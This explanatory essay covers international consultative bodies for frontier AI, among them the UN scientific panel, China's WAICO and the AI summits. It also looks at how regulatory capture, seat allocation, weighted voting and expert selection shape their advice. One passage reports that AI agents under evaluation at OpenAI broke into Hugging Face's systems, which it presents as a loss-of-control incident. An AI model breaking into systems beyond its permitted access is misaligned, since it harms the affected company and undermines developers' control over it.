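# International consultative bodies for frontier AI: how they are designed and how they can be captured

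## What consultative bodies are and what capture means

An international consultative body is a standing or recurring body that advises governments or gathers views for them, but cannot bind any state or company. Since 2023, governments and the United Nations have set up several to deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, called developers, build these models. Developers and the states that host them are the main regulated parties, meaning those whose conduct the advice should constrain. They usually have a place in the discussion too, which creates a risk of capture. Capture occurs when those a public body should constrain steer it away from the public interest and towards their own.

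### Advice, rules and standards

Consultative bodies differ from similar institutions in what happens to a company that ignores them. A company that ignores a regulator can lose money or its permission to operate. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A consultative body cannot compel a company in this way, and a developer that ignores its advice faces no consequences unless a government takes the advice up.

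States create a treaty organisation by signing an agreement that sets out what the members owe one another. Some treaty organisations can inspect their members and others do little more than host talks, so the legal form doesn't by itself show how much power an organisation has. For example, China's World AI Cooperation Organization was founded by an agreement that Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes as a treaty. The aims listed in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) are to promote cooperation and global governance, and none of them gives the organisation power over developers.

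A standards body writes technical specifications. A study group at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is working on how to identify and authenticate AI agents (AI systems that act on their own) and on what records an agent must leave behind. Standards are usually voluntary too, but they are precise enough for a product to pass or fail. Biometric Update points out that standards cannot settle who must comply, who inspects or what the penalty is; governments decide those questions.

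Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, made much the same distinction before most of the present bodies existed. They sorted eight functions an international institution might perform into two groups, one for research and the spread of technology, the other for rulemaking and enforcement. Their proposed Commission on Frontier AI, in the first group, would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks. Their proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization, in the second, would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance.

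States might settle for the first kind partly because a forum can still produce soft law when negotiations over a binding regime stall, according to *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new AI institutions (Maas and Villalobos, 2023). Soft law consists of informal standards of behaviour that nobody can enforce but that states may adopt anyway. The review also notes that US policy had been moving away from treaties and towards non-binding agreements for some time.

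Advice also requires very little of a reluctant state. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution behind both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), passed without a vote. By contrast, the 22 signatories of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of September 2026 wanted mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification. The United States and China did not sign. President Trump has since declared US opposition to any "globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yet his administration had agreed to a dialogue with Beijing, and both governments said its purpose was to "exchange views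 on risks and benefits", in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same pattern across AI diplomacy. Many companies and civil society groups attend the meetings, but states decide what goes on the agenda, what the text commits them to and whether they act on it. Advice may still be a first step towards rules, or a way to avoid them, and a body's founding documents will rarely show which.

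### Three jobs

Consultative bodies do three different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

One function of consultative bodies is to assess evidence. The UN General Assembly asked the UN Panel for one annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, plus thematic briefs when the Panel sees a need. That phrase closely resembles the motto of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. Such a body should tell governments what researchers know and how well established it is, and let governments decide how to respond.

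Another purpose of consultative bodies is to gather views. The Global Dialogue brings governments and other interested parties together for up to two days a year. Participants don't have to reach agreement, and two co-chairs write a summary afterwards.

The last is to recommend action, as the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI did in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Deliberative bodies also recommend action. These are consultative bodies whose members learn about a question, discuss it and reach a common recommendation.

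In practice, the jobs overlap. The UN Panel's first thematic brief dealt with an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, a US developer, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), a Panel member called for adapting existing safeguards and developing new ones, which amounts to a mild recommendation. It is hard to write about a failed safeguard without implying that somebody should fix it. The Global Dialogue's terms create a similar overlap, since the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

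Consultative bodies can assess evidence, gather views or make recommendations, and each job is open to a different kind of capture. Someone who wants to skew an assessment will try to influence which studies and data reach the experts. Someone who wants to skew a gathering of views will focus on who is invited and what the summary says. For a recommendation, they will focus on the wording, which governments may later copy into law.

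The main bodies and initiatives at the end of 2026 appear below. Some are not strictly consultative bodies. For example, the summits have no fixed membership, and the US–China dialogue consists only of talks between the two governments.

| Body or initiative | Convener | Members | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level Advisory Body on AI (2023–24) | UN Secretary-General | Individual experts | Report with recommendations |
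| UN Panel | UN General Assembly | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Annual report, thematic briefs |
| Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | Governments and other stakeholders | Co-chairs' summary |
| AI summits (since 2023) | Host governments | Invited governments, companies and others | Non-binding declarations |
| Network of safety institutes | Member governments | Government bodies that test advanced AI | Joint testing, shared methods |
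| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | 29 founding states | Founding agreement |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | The two governments | Exchange of views, channel for incident alerts |

### Stigler's theory of capture

Most discussion of capture starts from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He thought an industry wants four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against competing products or in favour of complementary ones, and fixed prices. He gave the most weight to control of entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

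Stigler argued that a small industry can win favorable regulation in a democracy because voters cannot practically inform themselves and vote on every issue. They therefore give their representatives wide discretion, while the industry closely follows the one issue its business depends on.

Stigler's main illustration was the weight limits that US states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. He predicted each state's limit from three variables: the number of trucks on farms, the average length of a rail haul (long hauls meant less competition from trucks) and the share of roads with a good surface. For four-wheeled trucks, these variables together accounted for about half of the variation across 48 states. The third variable stands for the public's interest in protecting its roads from damage, and it also worked in the expected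 direction, so the limits did not reflect the railroads' interests alone.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A fiftieth-anniversary reassessment in the online magazine ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's core weaknesses, with Stigler's famous sentence about industry acquiring regulation as the main example.

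Stigler's theory is hard to apply to consultative bodies for another reason. He thought industries wanted the state's power to coerce, and a consultative body has none. It cannot pay a subsidy or keep out a rival, so it is unclear why anyone would bother to capture it.

An industry might want to capture a body that can only advise because governments may turn its advice into rules. Such a body could also be well suited to satisfying public demand for oversight without constraining the industry much. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first US railroad regulator, because it "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while the supervision itself was almost entirely nominal.

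Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that Olney's letter does not prove the railroads captured the Commission, although it has long been cited as proof. The letter records what one interested lawyer expected the Commission to become, and it cannot show whether he was right.

### A stricter test

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both of Harvard, think scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. Stigler had proposed inferring a regulation's purpose from who benefited. But every regulation benefits somebody, so identifying the beneficiaries cannot distinguish a captured agency from a healthy one.

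Under one definition, a claim of capture has to establish that regulation was directed away from the public interest and towards the industry, that this happened "consistently or repeatedly", and that the industry brought it about through its own intent and action.

- **A baseline.** The claimant must offer an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could show to be wrong.
- **A shift.** Policy must have moved away from that baseline and towards the industry.
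- **Action and intent.** The industry must have sought the shift, and its efforts must plausibly have caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that an industry had a motive for capture, or that it benefited, is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that this high standard will lead them to miss some real cases, but they regard false diagnoses as the more common error at present. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting the standard among American cases, but even there they find industry action hard to prove.

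It is hard to find a baseline for judging whether a consultative body has been captured. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests that a statute can serve as a baseline because an elected legislature has passed it. No world legislature exists, so the nearest substitute is the body's mandate. The principles in the UN Panel's mandate include independence, scientific credibility and rigour, and observers can check the Panel's procedures against them. These principles are of little help in deciding whether a particular paragraph on, say, model testing serves the public.

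Two refinements by Carpenter and Moss carry over more easily. First, capture comes in degrees. It is weak if the public still gains from the regulation, though less than it should, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. A weakly captured body may therefore be worth keeping. Second, the captor need not be an industry. Their definition allows for other interests, and in international bodies a powerful state is an obvious candidate.

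The third is what they call corrosive capture, in which firms make rules weaker or cheaper to comply with than the public interest would recommend. Most recent complaints about capture are of this type. Stigler worried about the opposite, rules that incumbents welcome because they keep rivals out, and that concern persists in AI policy. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written specially for new technologies tend to entrench the largest technology companies. Broad testing requirements before release, for example, could burden small developers more than large ones. The strictness of a body's advice therefore doesn't show whether the body has been captured. Developers who dislike rules might push for lenient advice, those who can afford to comply might push for strict advice, and either kind of advice might also be correct.

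### Influence and persuasion

Regulated parties routinely influence advice, and much of this influence is harmless or useful. Ho and colleagues' paper, for example, had eleven authors, of whom three worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI and another was a contractor for OpenAI. Companies with a large stake in how states organise AI governance therefore influenced one of the standard surveys of the options. To call this capture, one would have to show that the survey departs, in the developers' favour, from a reasonable account of the public interest, and that the developers intended this. The affiliations are only a reason to read the paper carefully.

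A panel that is persuaded by good evidence has not been captured. Suppose a developer gives its test results to a panel, outside researchers reproduce them, and the panel revises its view of a risk. Even if the revision pleases the developer, the panel has done what it should, because the results would justify the revision no matter who supplied them.

*Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai 2016) uses a formal model to show why capture is hard to separate from the supply of useful information. In the model, capture is a shift in a policymaker's preferences that the industry pays for. The industry can spend its money on rent-seeking, which only shifts the preferences, or on activity that also produces information and so reduces uncertainty about the policy. It produces this information partly because doing so can shift the policymaker's preferences, so a policymaker who was immune to capture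 would receive less of it. Complete immunity is therefore not, in general, the best design. This is a theoretical result and offers only limited guidance for designing a UN panel, but it is a reason to doubt the simple remedy of keeping the companies out.

### Why frontier AI is a hard case

There are few AI developers, and Stigler's theory predicts that small groups with a large stake will succeed because they can organise more easily than the public. But the developers do not all want the same thing. In November 2026, The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* described figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX as urging a slowdown in AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. When the industry is split, a claim of capture has to specify whose interest prevailed.

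Most of the developers are also concentrated in two countries, the United States and China. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the digital-rights advocate Nighat Dad says that only a few companies and their host governments can apply "the brakes". In the American cases that Carpenter and Moss discuss, a legislature and courts have authority over both the agency and the industry and can correct either. No comparable institution has authority over the US and Chinese governments, which are themselves regulated parties and have their own companies to protect.

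The third difficulty is getting evidence, which seems to me the most serious problem for a body that can only advise. Climate scientists have rich public data and study mechanisms they understand well, while researchers who study the effects of digital technologies often cannot get the data. Maas and Villalobos take this contrast from earlier work on information technology. Economists call the problem an information asymmetry, because the party being consulted knows facts that the body cannot check. The gap is widest for unreleased models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested and were not yet available to customers, and OpenAI held the internal records.

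Waiting for better evidence also carries a risk. The UN Panel's preliminary report, as described in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), warned that governments may get clear evidence only after the chance to use it has passed. A body that advises early has to rely on what developers choose to disclose, and outsiders have no settled baseline against which to measure a shift. If a developer never mentions an unwelcome test result, there is no altered draft or lobbying letter to find, so Carpenter and Moss's third condition will go unproven whatever the developer intended.

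## How seats and votes are shared out

The founders of a consultative body must decide who may join, whether companies and civil society groups have seats alongside governments, how members differ from observers, how much each vote counts and who pays. These choices affect the risk of capture because the countries and companies that know most about frontier AI are also the ones the advice should constrain. The body will know less if it excludes them, but if they hold most of the votes, it may advise whatever suits them.

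### Open and selective membership

Much of the early international work on AI took place in selective groups. According to a widely repeated count, 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of seven major AI initiatives, and only seven countries took part in all of them. The count appears to come from *Governing AI for Humanity*, which the UN's High-level Advisory Body published in September 2024. It excluded the UN's own work and included a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so at most seven countries could have taken part in all the initiatives. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it predates the UN Panel, the Global Dialogue and China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

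In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tried to work out where the Chinese organisation fits among its rivals. They wrote in June, a month before the first states signed the founding agreement, so they had to rely on China's stated plans. Four of the five authors are at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

They coded fifteen instruments and institutions by their rules of entry. Some admit states that share certain political values, some admit states with certain capabilities, some are regional or simply clubs, and some are open to every state. A breadth score runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership. A formalisation score from 0 to 5 counts how many of five features a body has: a secretariat, a budget, a public charter, rules for voting and a definite set of members. The authors also scored how strongly each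 founding text stresses certain principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

| Instrument or body | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all states | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Open to all states | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
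| BRICS statement | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| African Union strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Open to all states | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Dialogue and UN Panel | Open to all states | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide | Regional | 0.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Seoul summit | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
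| OECD principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of safety institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues see two approaches to membership behind these numbers. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, asks its members to share a commitment to human rights and democratic values. This keeps the group small but makes it easier for members to agree on rules. WAICO's plans required only that a member be a sovereign state, which allows a much wider coalition whose members have less in common. The two kinds of body also have different priorities. None of the eight Western and like-minded instruments makes closing the gap between rich and poor countries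 central to its agenda, while six of the other seven do.

On the authors' map, only WAICO and the 2023 Chinese initiative that preceded it combine universal membership with an emphasis on sovereignty and development. They conclude that WAICO would fill a position no existing multilateral body holds. One objection is that the map omits the International Telecommunication Union, which has universal membership and works on the digital divide. The authors reply that it is a technical UN agency, not a general-purpose organisation for AI governance.

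The scoring is a bigger weakness. UNESCO's Recommendation is as open as the Chinese initiative and scores only half a point lower on orientation, the smallest difference the coding allows. The index also adds three principles and subtracts two, so a body that fully stressed all five would score +1 and appear to lean towards development. The paper acknowledges that other readers might score the cases differently, and it does not yet test whether independent coders would agree. The difference in entry rules doesn't depend on the index and is easier to check than the supposedly empty position.

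### WAICO since July 2026

The 29 original signatories met in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Another eight signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 12 August China's foreign minister was speaking of 38 founding states. SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, names 37 of them in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026): 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, but no member of the G7 or the EU.

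After signing such an agreement, states usually have to ratify or accept it at home. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a personal page that relays a foreign ministry briefing, reports that China's legislature ratified it in November. Russia's government accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives the same date for the agreement's own entry into force, but this may be a mix-up with the decree, so it is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Members have nonetheless started to meet. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics.

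Guey and colleagues made three predictions about WAICO. They expected its members to be mainly developing countries that the Western-led bodies had left out, and this has largely come true. They expected no political condition on entry, and the agreement is open to all states. They also expected little overlap in membership with the Global Partnership on AI, which holds so far, although at least Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both.

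WAICO's proposed design scored one out of five for formalisation, but that score is now out of date. The agreement's text provides for a council, a secretariat, annual dues and voting rules, according to *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a commentary by Anna Sytnik (Сытник), a member of a Russian expert council on BRICS. On paper, WAICO would now score four or five.

An open invitation hasn't produced universal membership. Thirty-eight states are about a fifth of the UN's members, and only ten more than the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit that Guey and colleagues code as a club. Their breadth score measures which states may join rather than how many do. Sytnik counts seven of the eleven BRICS countries as signatories; India, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are not.

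Joining WAICO may also put a state's other memberships at risk. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on supply chains for AI and chips. WAICO's agreement permits this, but Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that states joining a competing Chinese system could lose their place in the American one. China has also invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, and its ambassador in Washington has invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. If the United States joined, WAICO would include the governments of both leading AI powers, which would change it far more than another ten small members would.

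### Summits by invitation

The host government of each AI summit decides whom to invite. The series has no founding treaty or fixed membership, and each host has largely set its own agenda. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, think this informality helped at first. The early hosts could concentrate on the most capable systems, bring in the companies that built them and get promises quickly. In Seoul in 2024, for example, companies promised to present their risk-management frameworks at the next summit, in Paris.

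The drawback is that the series depends heavily on its host. Velasco and colleagues warn that later hosts may know less about AI safety than the early ones. The French hosts added tracks on subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture. The memo describes this breadth as valuable but risky, because the summits could draw in many more technology companies and get caught up in older disputes, such as those about social media.

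It proposes dividing participation into two tracks. A core group would deal with the governance of advanced AI, and a wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public. Countries might qualify for the core group through their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, concentration of experts or regulatory frameworks. Leading AI companies would also join the core group. The core group would choose future hosts from its own members, and a steering committee drawn from it could propose countries for the wider group.

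This would make invitations less arbitrary, because a government could read the criteria and argue that it met them. But a country outside the core group could attend and still have no say over who hosts the next summit. The criteria also favour the governments and companies whose conduct is at issue. The memo has thirty authors, two of them from Google DeepMind, and it states that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

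### Companies, civil society and observers

WAICO is an organisation of states. Its council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to SESEC. Bangladesh has chosen to observe rather than join. Observers can usually follow the discussion but not vote, so the status suits a government that wants information from one camp without committing itself to it. Where members decide by consensus, an observer mainly gives up the power to block a decision.

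*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* goes furthest towards giving companies a formal role. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, proposed the forum in about 2023. It would include the members of the G20, a group of major economies, and any other state that is home to a generative AI company above a certain threshold of computing power. Companies above the threshold would also be full voting members, while academics and civil society groups would sit only on advisory committees. The forum would set common standards that national regulators could then adopt, but it would have no treaty and no power to bind anyone.

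Companies with seats can explain what their systems do and say which proposals would not work. Other members can also see what the companies ask for and how they vote, which is harder when companies lobby governments in private. There is a precedent for private members in the International Labour Organization, which gives employers and workers votes alongside governments. But FAIRR lacks the counterweight that workers' votes provide there, because the people most likely to oppose the companies would advise without voting.

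Companies can contribute to a body's work even when they are excluded from membership, so a list of members is a poor guide to who has shaped its papers. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which proposes a global framework centred on the UN, lists staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the developer MiniMax among its experts and contributors. Their involvement is openly disclosed and not improper.

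### Equal and weighted votes

Each WAICO member has one vote in the council. Members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, can decide by a two-thirds majority. With all 38 founding states voting, 26 could pass a decision and 13 could block one. China also has only one vote, so it has no special power when the council votes.

Sytnik points out that equal votes in the council do not give members an equal part in preparing its decisions. The headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the depositary, which officially keeps the agreement. Members must consider regional balance when choosing the council's chair and forming the secretariat, but they do not have to rotate posts between regions. The agreement does not provide for a permanent independent scientific body, so members without their own experts may have to rely on papers from the secretariat or from better-equipped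 members.

In FAIRR, governments together would have twice as many votes as companies together, so that companies could not outvote them. Each government's share would depend on how many qualifying companies its country hosted, with a minimum of one vote.

The two-to-one ratio protects governments as a group, but it does less for governments without large AI companies. Suppose ten companies qualify, six of them American, and each has one vote. Governments then share twenty votes. Setting aside the one-vote minimum, the US government would hold twelve of these. It and the six American companies would together hold 18 of the 30 votes, a majority. The minimum would move some votes to other states, though SCSP doesn't give enough detail to work out how many. The US government and American companies will not always agree, but when they do, each company adds to their combined total twice, once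 through its own vote and once by increasing the government's share.

Under weighted voting, a member's share of the votes can also differ greatly from its power. In the 1960s the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised a way to measure the difference. The method is to list every combination of members that could pass a proposal, then count a member's vote as decisive in each combination that could not pass it without that member. A member's Banzhaf index is its share of all the decisive votes.

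If four members, A, B, C and D, have 45, 35, 10 and 10 votes, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass, eight combinations of members can pass it.

| Members in favour | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 80 | A, B |
| A, C | 55 | A, C |
| A, D | 55 | A, D |
| A, B, C | 90 | A |
| A, B, D | 90 | A |
| A, C, D | 65 | A |
| B, C, D | 55 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | None |

Of the twelve decisive votes, A has six (50%) and the other three have two each (16.7%). B has three and a half times as many votes as C but no more power, because A can win with any one partner and the others can win without A only if all three join together.

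Changing the threshold can greatly change how much power each member has. If the same members need 67 votes to pass a proposal, A and B can pass anything together, and nothing passes without both of them. Each then has half the power, while C and D have none. Luxembourg was in a similar position to C and D in the early European Economic Community when members voted on proposals from the European Commission. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one, with twelve needed to pass. Luxembourg's vote could be decisive only if the other countries in favour had exactly eleven votes between them, which was impossible because each had an even number.

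A body that weighted votes by computing power or market size could therefore misjudge how much influence each member has. Its designers might intend to give the second-largest AI power a substantial say but leave it with no more influence than a small member, or give small members votes that can never change an outcome. They would need to calculate each member's voting power from the actual weights and threshold, and recalculate it as companies built data centres or market sizes changed. They would also need to measure computing power, and the companies know best how much they have.

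The Banzhaf index treats every combination of members as equally likely, but in practice allies vote together and some rivals rarely do. The index is also of little use for a body that never votes, where influence comes from drafting, persuasion and the threat to walk out. But a member can still bargain with its voting weight in a body that prefers consensus, if everyone knows that a vote will follow when consensus fails.

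### Who pays

SCSP wanted governments to provide most of FAIRR's budget, because it thought that even the appearance of capture by corporate funders would undermine the forum. Each government would pay according to its share of the votes. Companies would cover a minority of the budget, split by market capitalisation, the total value of their shares. Unlisted companies have no market price, so the forum would need some other way to value them. A country that hosted many developers would have more votes and pay more, which seems fair but would leave the forum dependent on a few large contributors.

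Companies have no votes in WAICO, but they could help fund it. Besides annual dues, WAICO may accept voluntary contributions from states, companies and individuals if the council approves, and it may earn income from joint projects. According to Sytnik, the agreement does not limit one donor's share, require a public register of contributions or include a separate procedure for conflicts of interest. These gaps might make it hard for outsiders to tell if a donor had influenced WAICO, but they are not evidence that one has.

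Members also have to pay to attend. Flights, hotels and staff time are hardest for small governments to afford, and an open invitation, such as the one to the Global Dialogue, doesn't cover these costs. Neither SESEC nor Sytnik mentions a travel fund in WAICO's agreement, and SCSP's proposal deals only with the secretariat and operating costs. Of the eight countries that signed WAICO's agreement at the end of July, only Brunei and Togo sent ministers, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The other six relied on diplomats already posted to China. That is normal for a signature, but a working group on testing AI models needs people who understand the subject. A government that can't afford to send them has little influence beyond its vote. If the host country or a company pays instead, it may gain some say in who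 comes.

### Small groups and the countries left out

A small group can bring together the few governments and companies whose decisions matter most, which is the usual argument for one, but it can just as easily leave out essential members. The Bletchley summit supports the argument, since both the United States and China signed its declaration. The G7 and the network of safety institutes are among the narrowest bodies in Guey and colleagues' table, and neither includes China. Members chosen for shared values will usually agree more easily, but a group is more likely to include every major developer's home government if it chooses members by capability.

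Countries outside such a group have less reason to follow its advice, and a consultative body cannot make them. They can also organise elsewhere. SCSP argued for including China partly to prevent forum shopping, in which a state moves an issue to a body whose members or rules favour it. SCSP feared that an excluded China might gather other countries around its own rules. Guey and colleagues similarly interpret WAICO as an attempt by dissatisfied states to contest the terms of existing bodies, though China might well have founded it regardless of what the Western groups did.

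Economic weight can partly make up for a lack of legitimacy. SCSP hoped that FAIRR would cover enough of the world economy that non-members would also follow its standards, since businesses and investors might avoid countries that ignored them. It pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body on money laundering, whose public listing of Pakistan affected foreign investment there. However, countries that comply because of such pressure may abandon the standards once it eases.

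WAICO has the opposite problem. SESEC cites a Chinese exchange centre's estimate that WAICO's first 37 members cover nearly half the world's territory and population, but most of them have limited technological capabilities. China is the only member with several frontier developers. The others can speak for many of the people AI will affect, but they have little control over how companies build it. They also have practical reasons to stay on good terms with China, which has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and offered 30 countries a weather-warning system. These offers might win votes without changing anyone's view of the advice. But members might simply have joined for these benefits, which on Carpenter and Moss's test would not prove capture on their own.

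The UN has divided the work between the Global Dialogue, which is open to every member state, and the UN Panel, which has 40 expert members. This keeps the panel small without formally excluding any country from the wider discussion, but it makes the choice of those 40 people much more important.

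## How expert members are chosen

The General Assembly gave all 40 seats on the UN Panel to individual experts and none to governments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written during the negotiations, had proposed a council of 40 member states, a separate committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, and four working groups. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the role of governments was contentious. The bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it. There was much wider agreement that the Panel should be independent of the big technology companies.

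### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

Selection began with an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Applicants completed an online form and emailed a CV of up to three pages, in English. The post is unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, and UN employees could not apply. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, so about one in 65 applicants got a seat.

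Three UN bodies then reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO. Secretary-General António Guterres called this an "independent review" in a UN statement on the appointments, *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. He had announced his list of 40 on 4 February 2026. The General Assembly voted to appoint all 40 for a three-year term ending on 11 February 2029, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations.

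In the resolution founding the panel, the UN General Assembly had told Guterres to choose members for their outstanding expertise in AI or a related field and for an interdisciplinary perspective, while balancing regions and genders. He also had to take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation.

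These criteria leave a lot to judgement. The FAQ lists them but does not explain how the reviewers weighed expertise against balance, or how many of the 40 members were nominated by a government. A US delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. The complaint came with a much broader objection to international authority over AI, but it is partly justified on its own, because an unsuccessful applicant could not work out from the published criteria why someone else was preferable.

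Ukraine supported the Panel but was concerned about a potential conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly still appointed everyone on the list.

### Who the members are

The Panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Most members are academics, but the short biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page list a tie to a technology company for eleven of the 40.

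| Member | Country on the UN's list | Company | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft | Leads a laboratory in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | France | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Meta | Research director |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce | Chief scientist |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Sberbank | Managing director for "human-centric AI" |
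| Román Orús | Spain | Multiverse Computing | Co-founder and senior executive |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | Cabo Verde | CoastGIS | Chief executive |
| Tuka Alhanai | United Arab Emirates | Ghamut | Founding partner, alongside a university post |
| Vukosi Marivate | South Africa | Lelapa AI | Co-founder, alongside a university post |
| Piotr Sankowski | Poland | MIM Solutions | Co-founder, alongside a university post |
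| Jian Wang | China | Alibaba Cloud | Founder, now directs a research laboratory |

Eleven is probably an undercount, because the biographies are only a few lines long and don't cover shares, consulting fees or research grants. Leslie Teo of Singapore, for example, serves on several boards that his biography does not name. But some of these ties matter far more than others. A co-founder of a small African AI company has much less to gain from lenient advice on frontier models than an employee of Google DeepMind or Meta, which build them.

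Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big US technology companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. He doubts that the Panel can stay free of undue industry influence with these members on it, since some of the companies face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

The four count towards the totals for Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, and both of the Panel's American members are university professors. The limit of two members per nationality therefore did not restrict the number from American companies. The limit on affiliations is also a weak barrier, because it allows two people from each company and the resolution sets no ceiling for industry as a whole.

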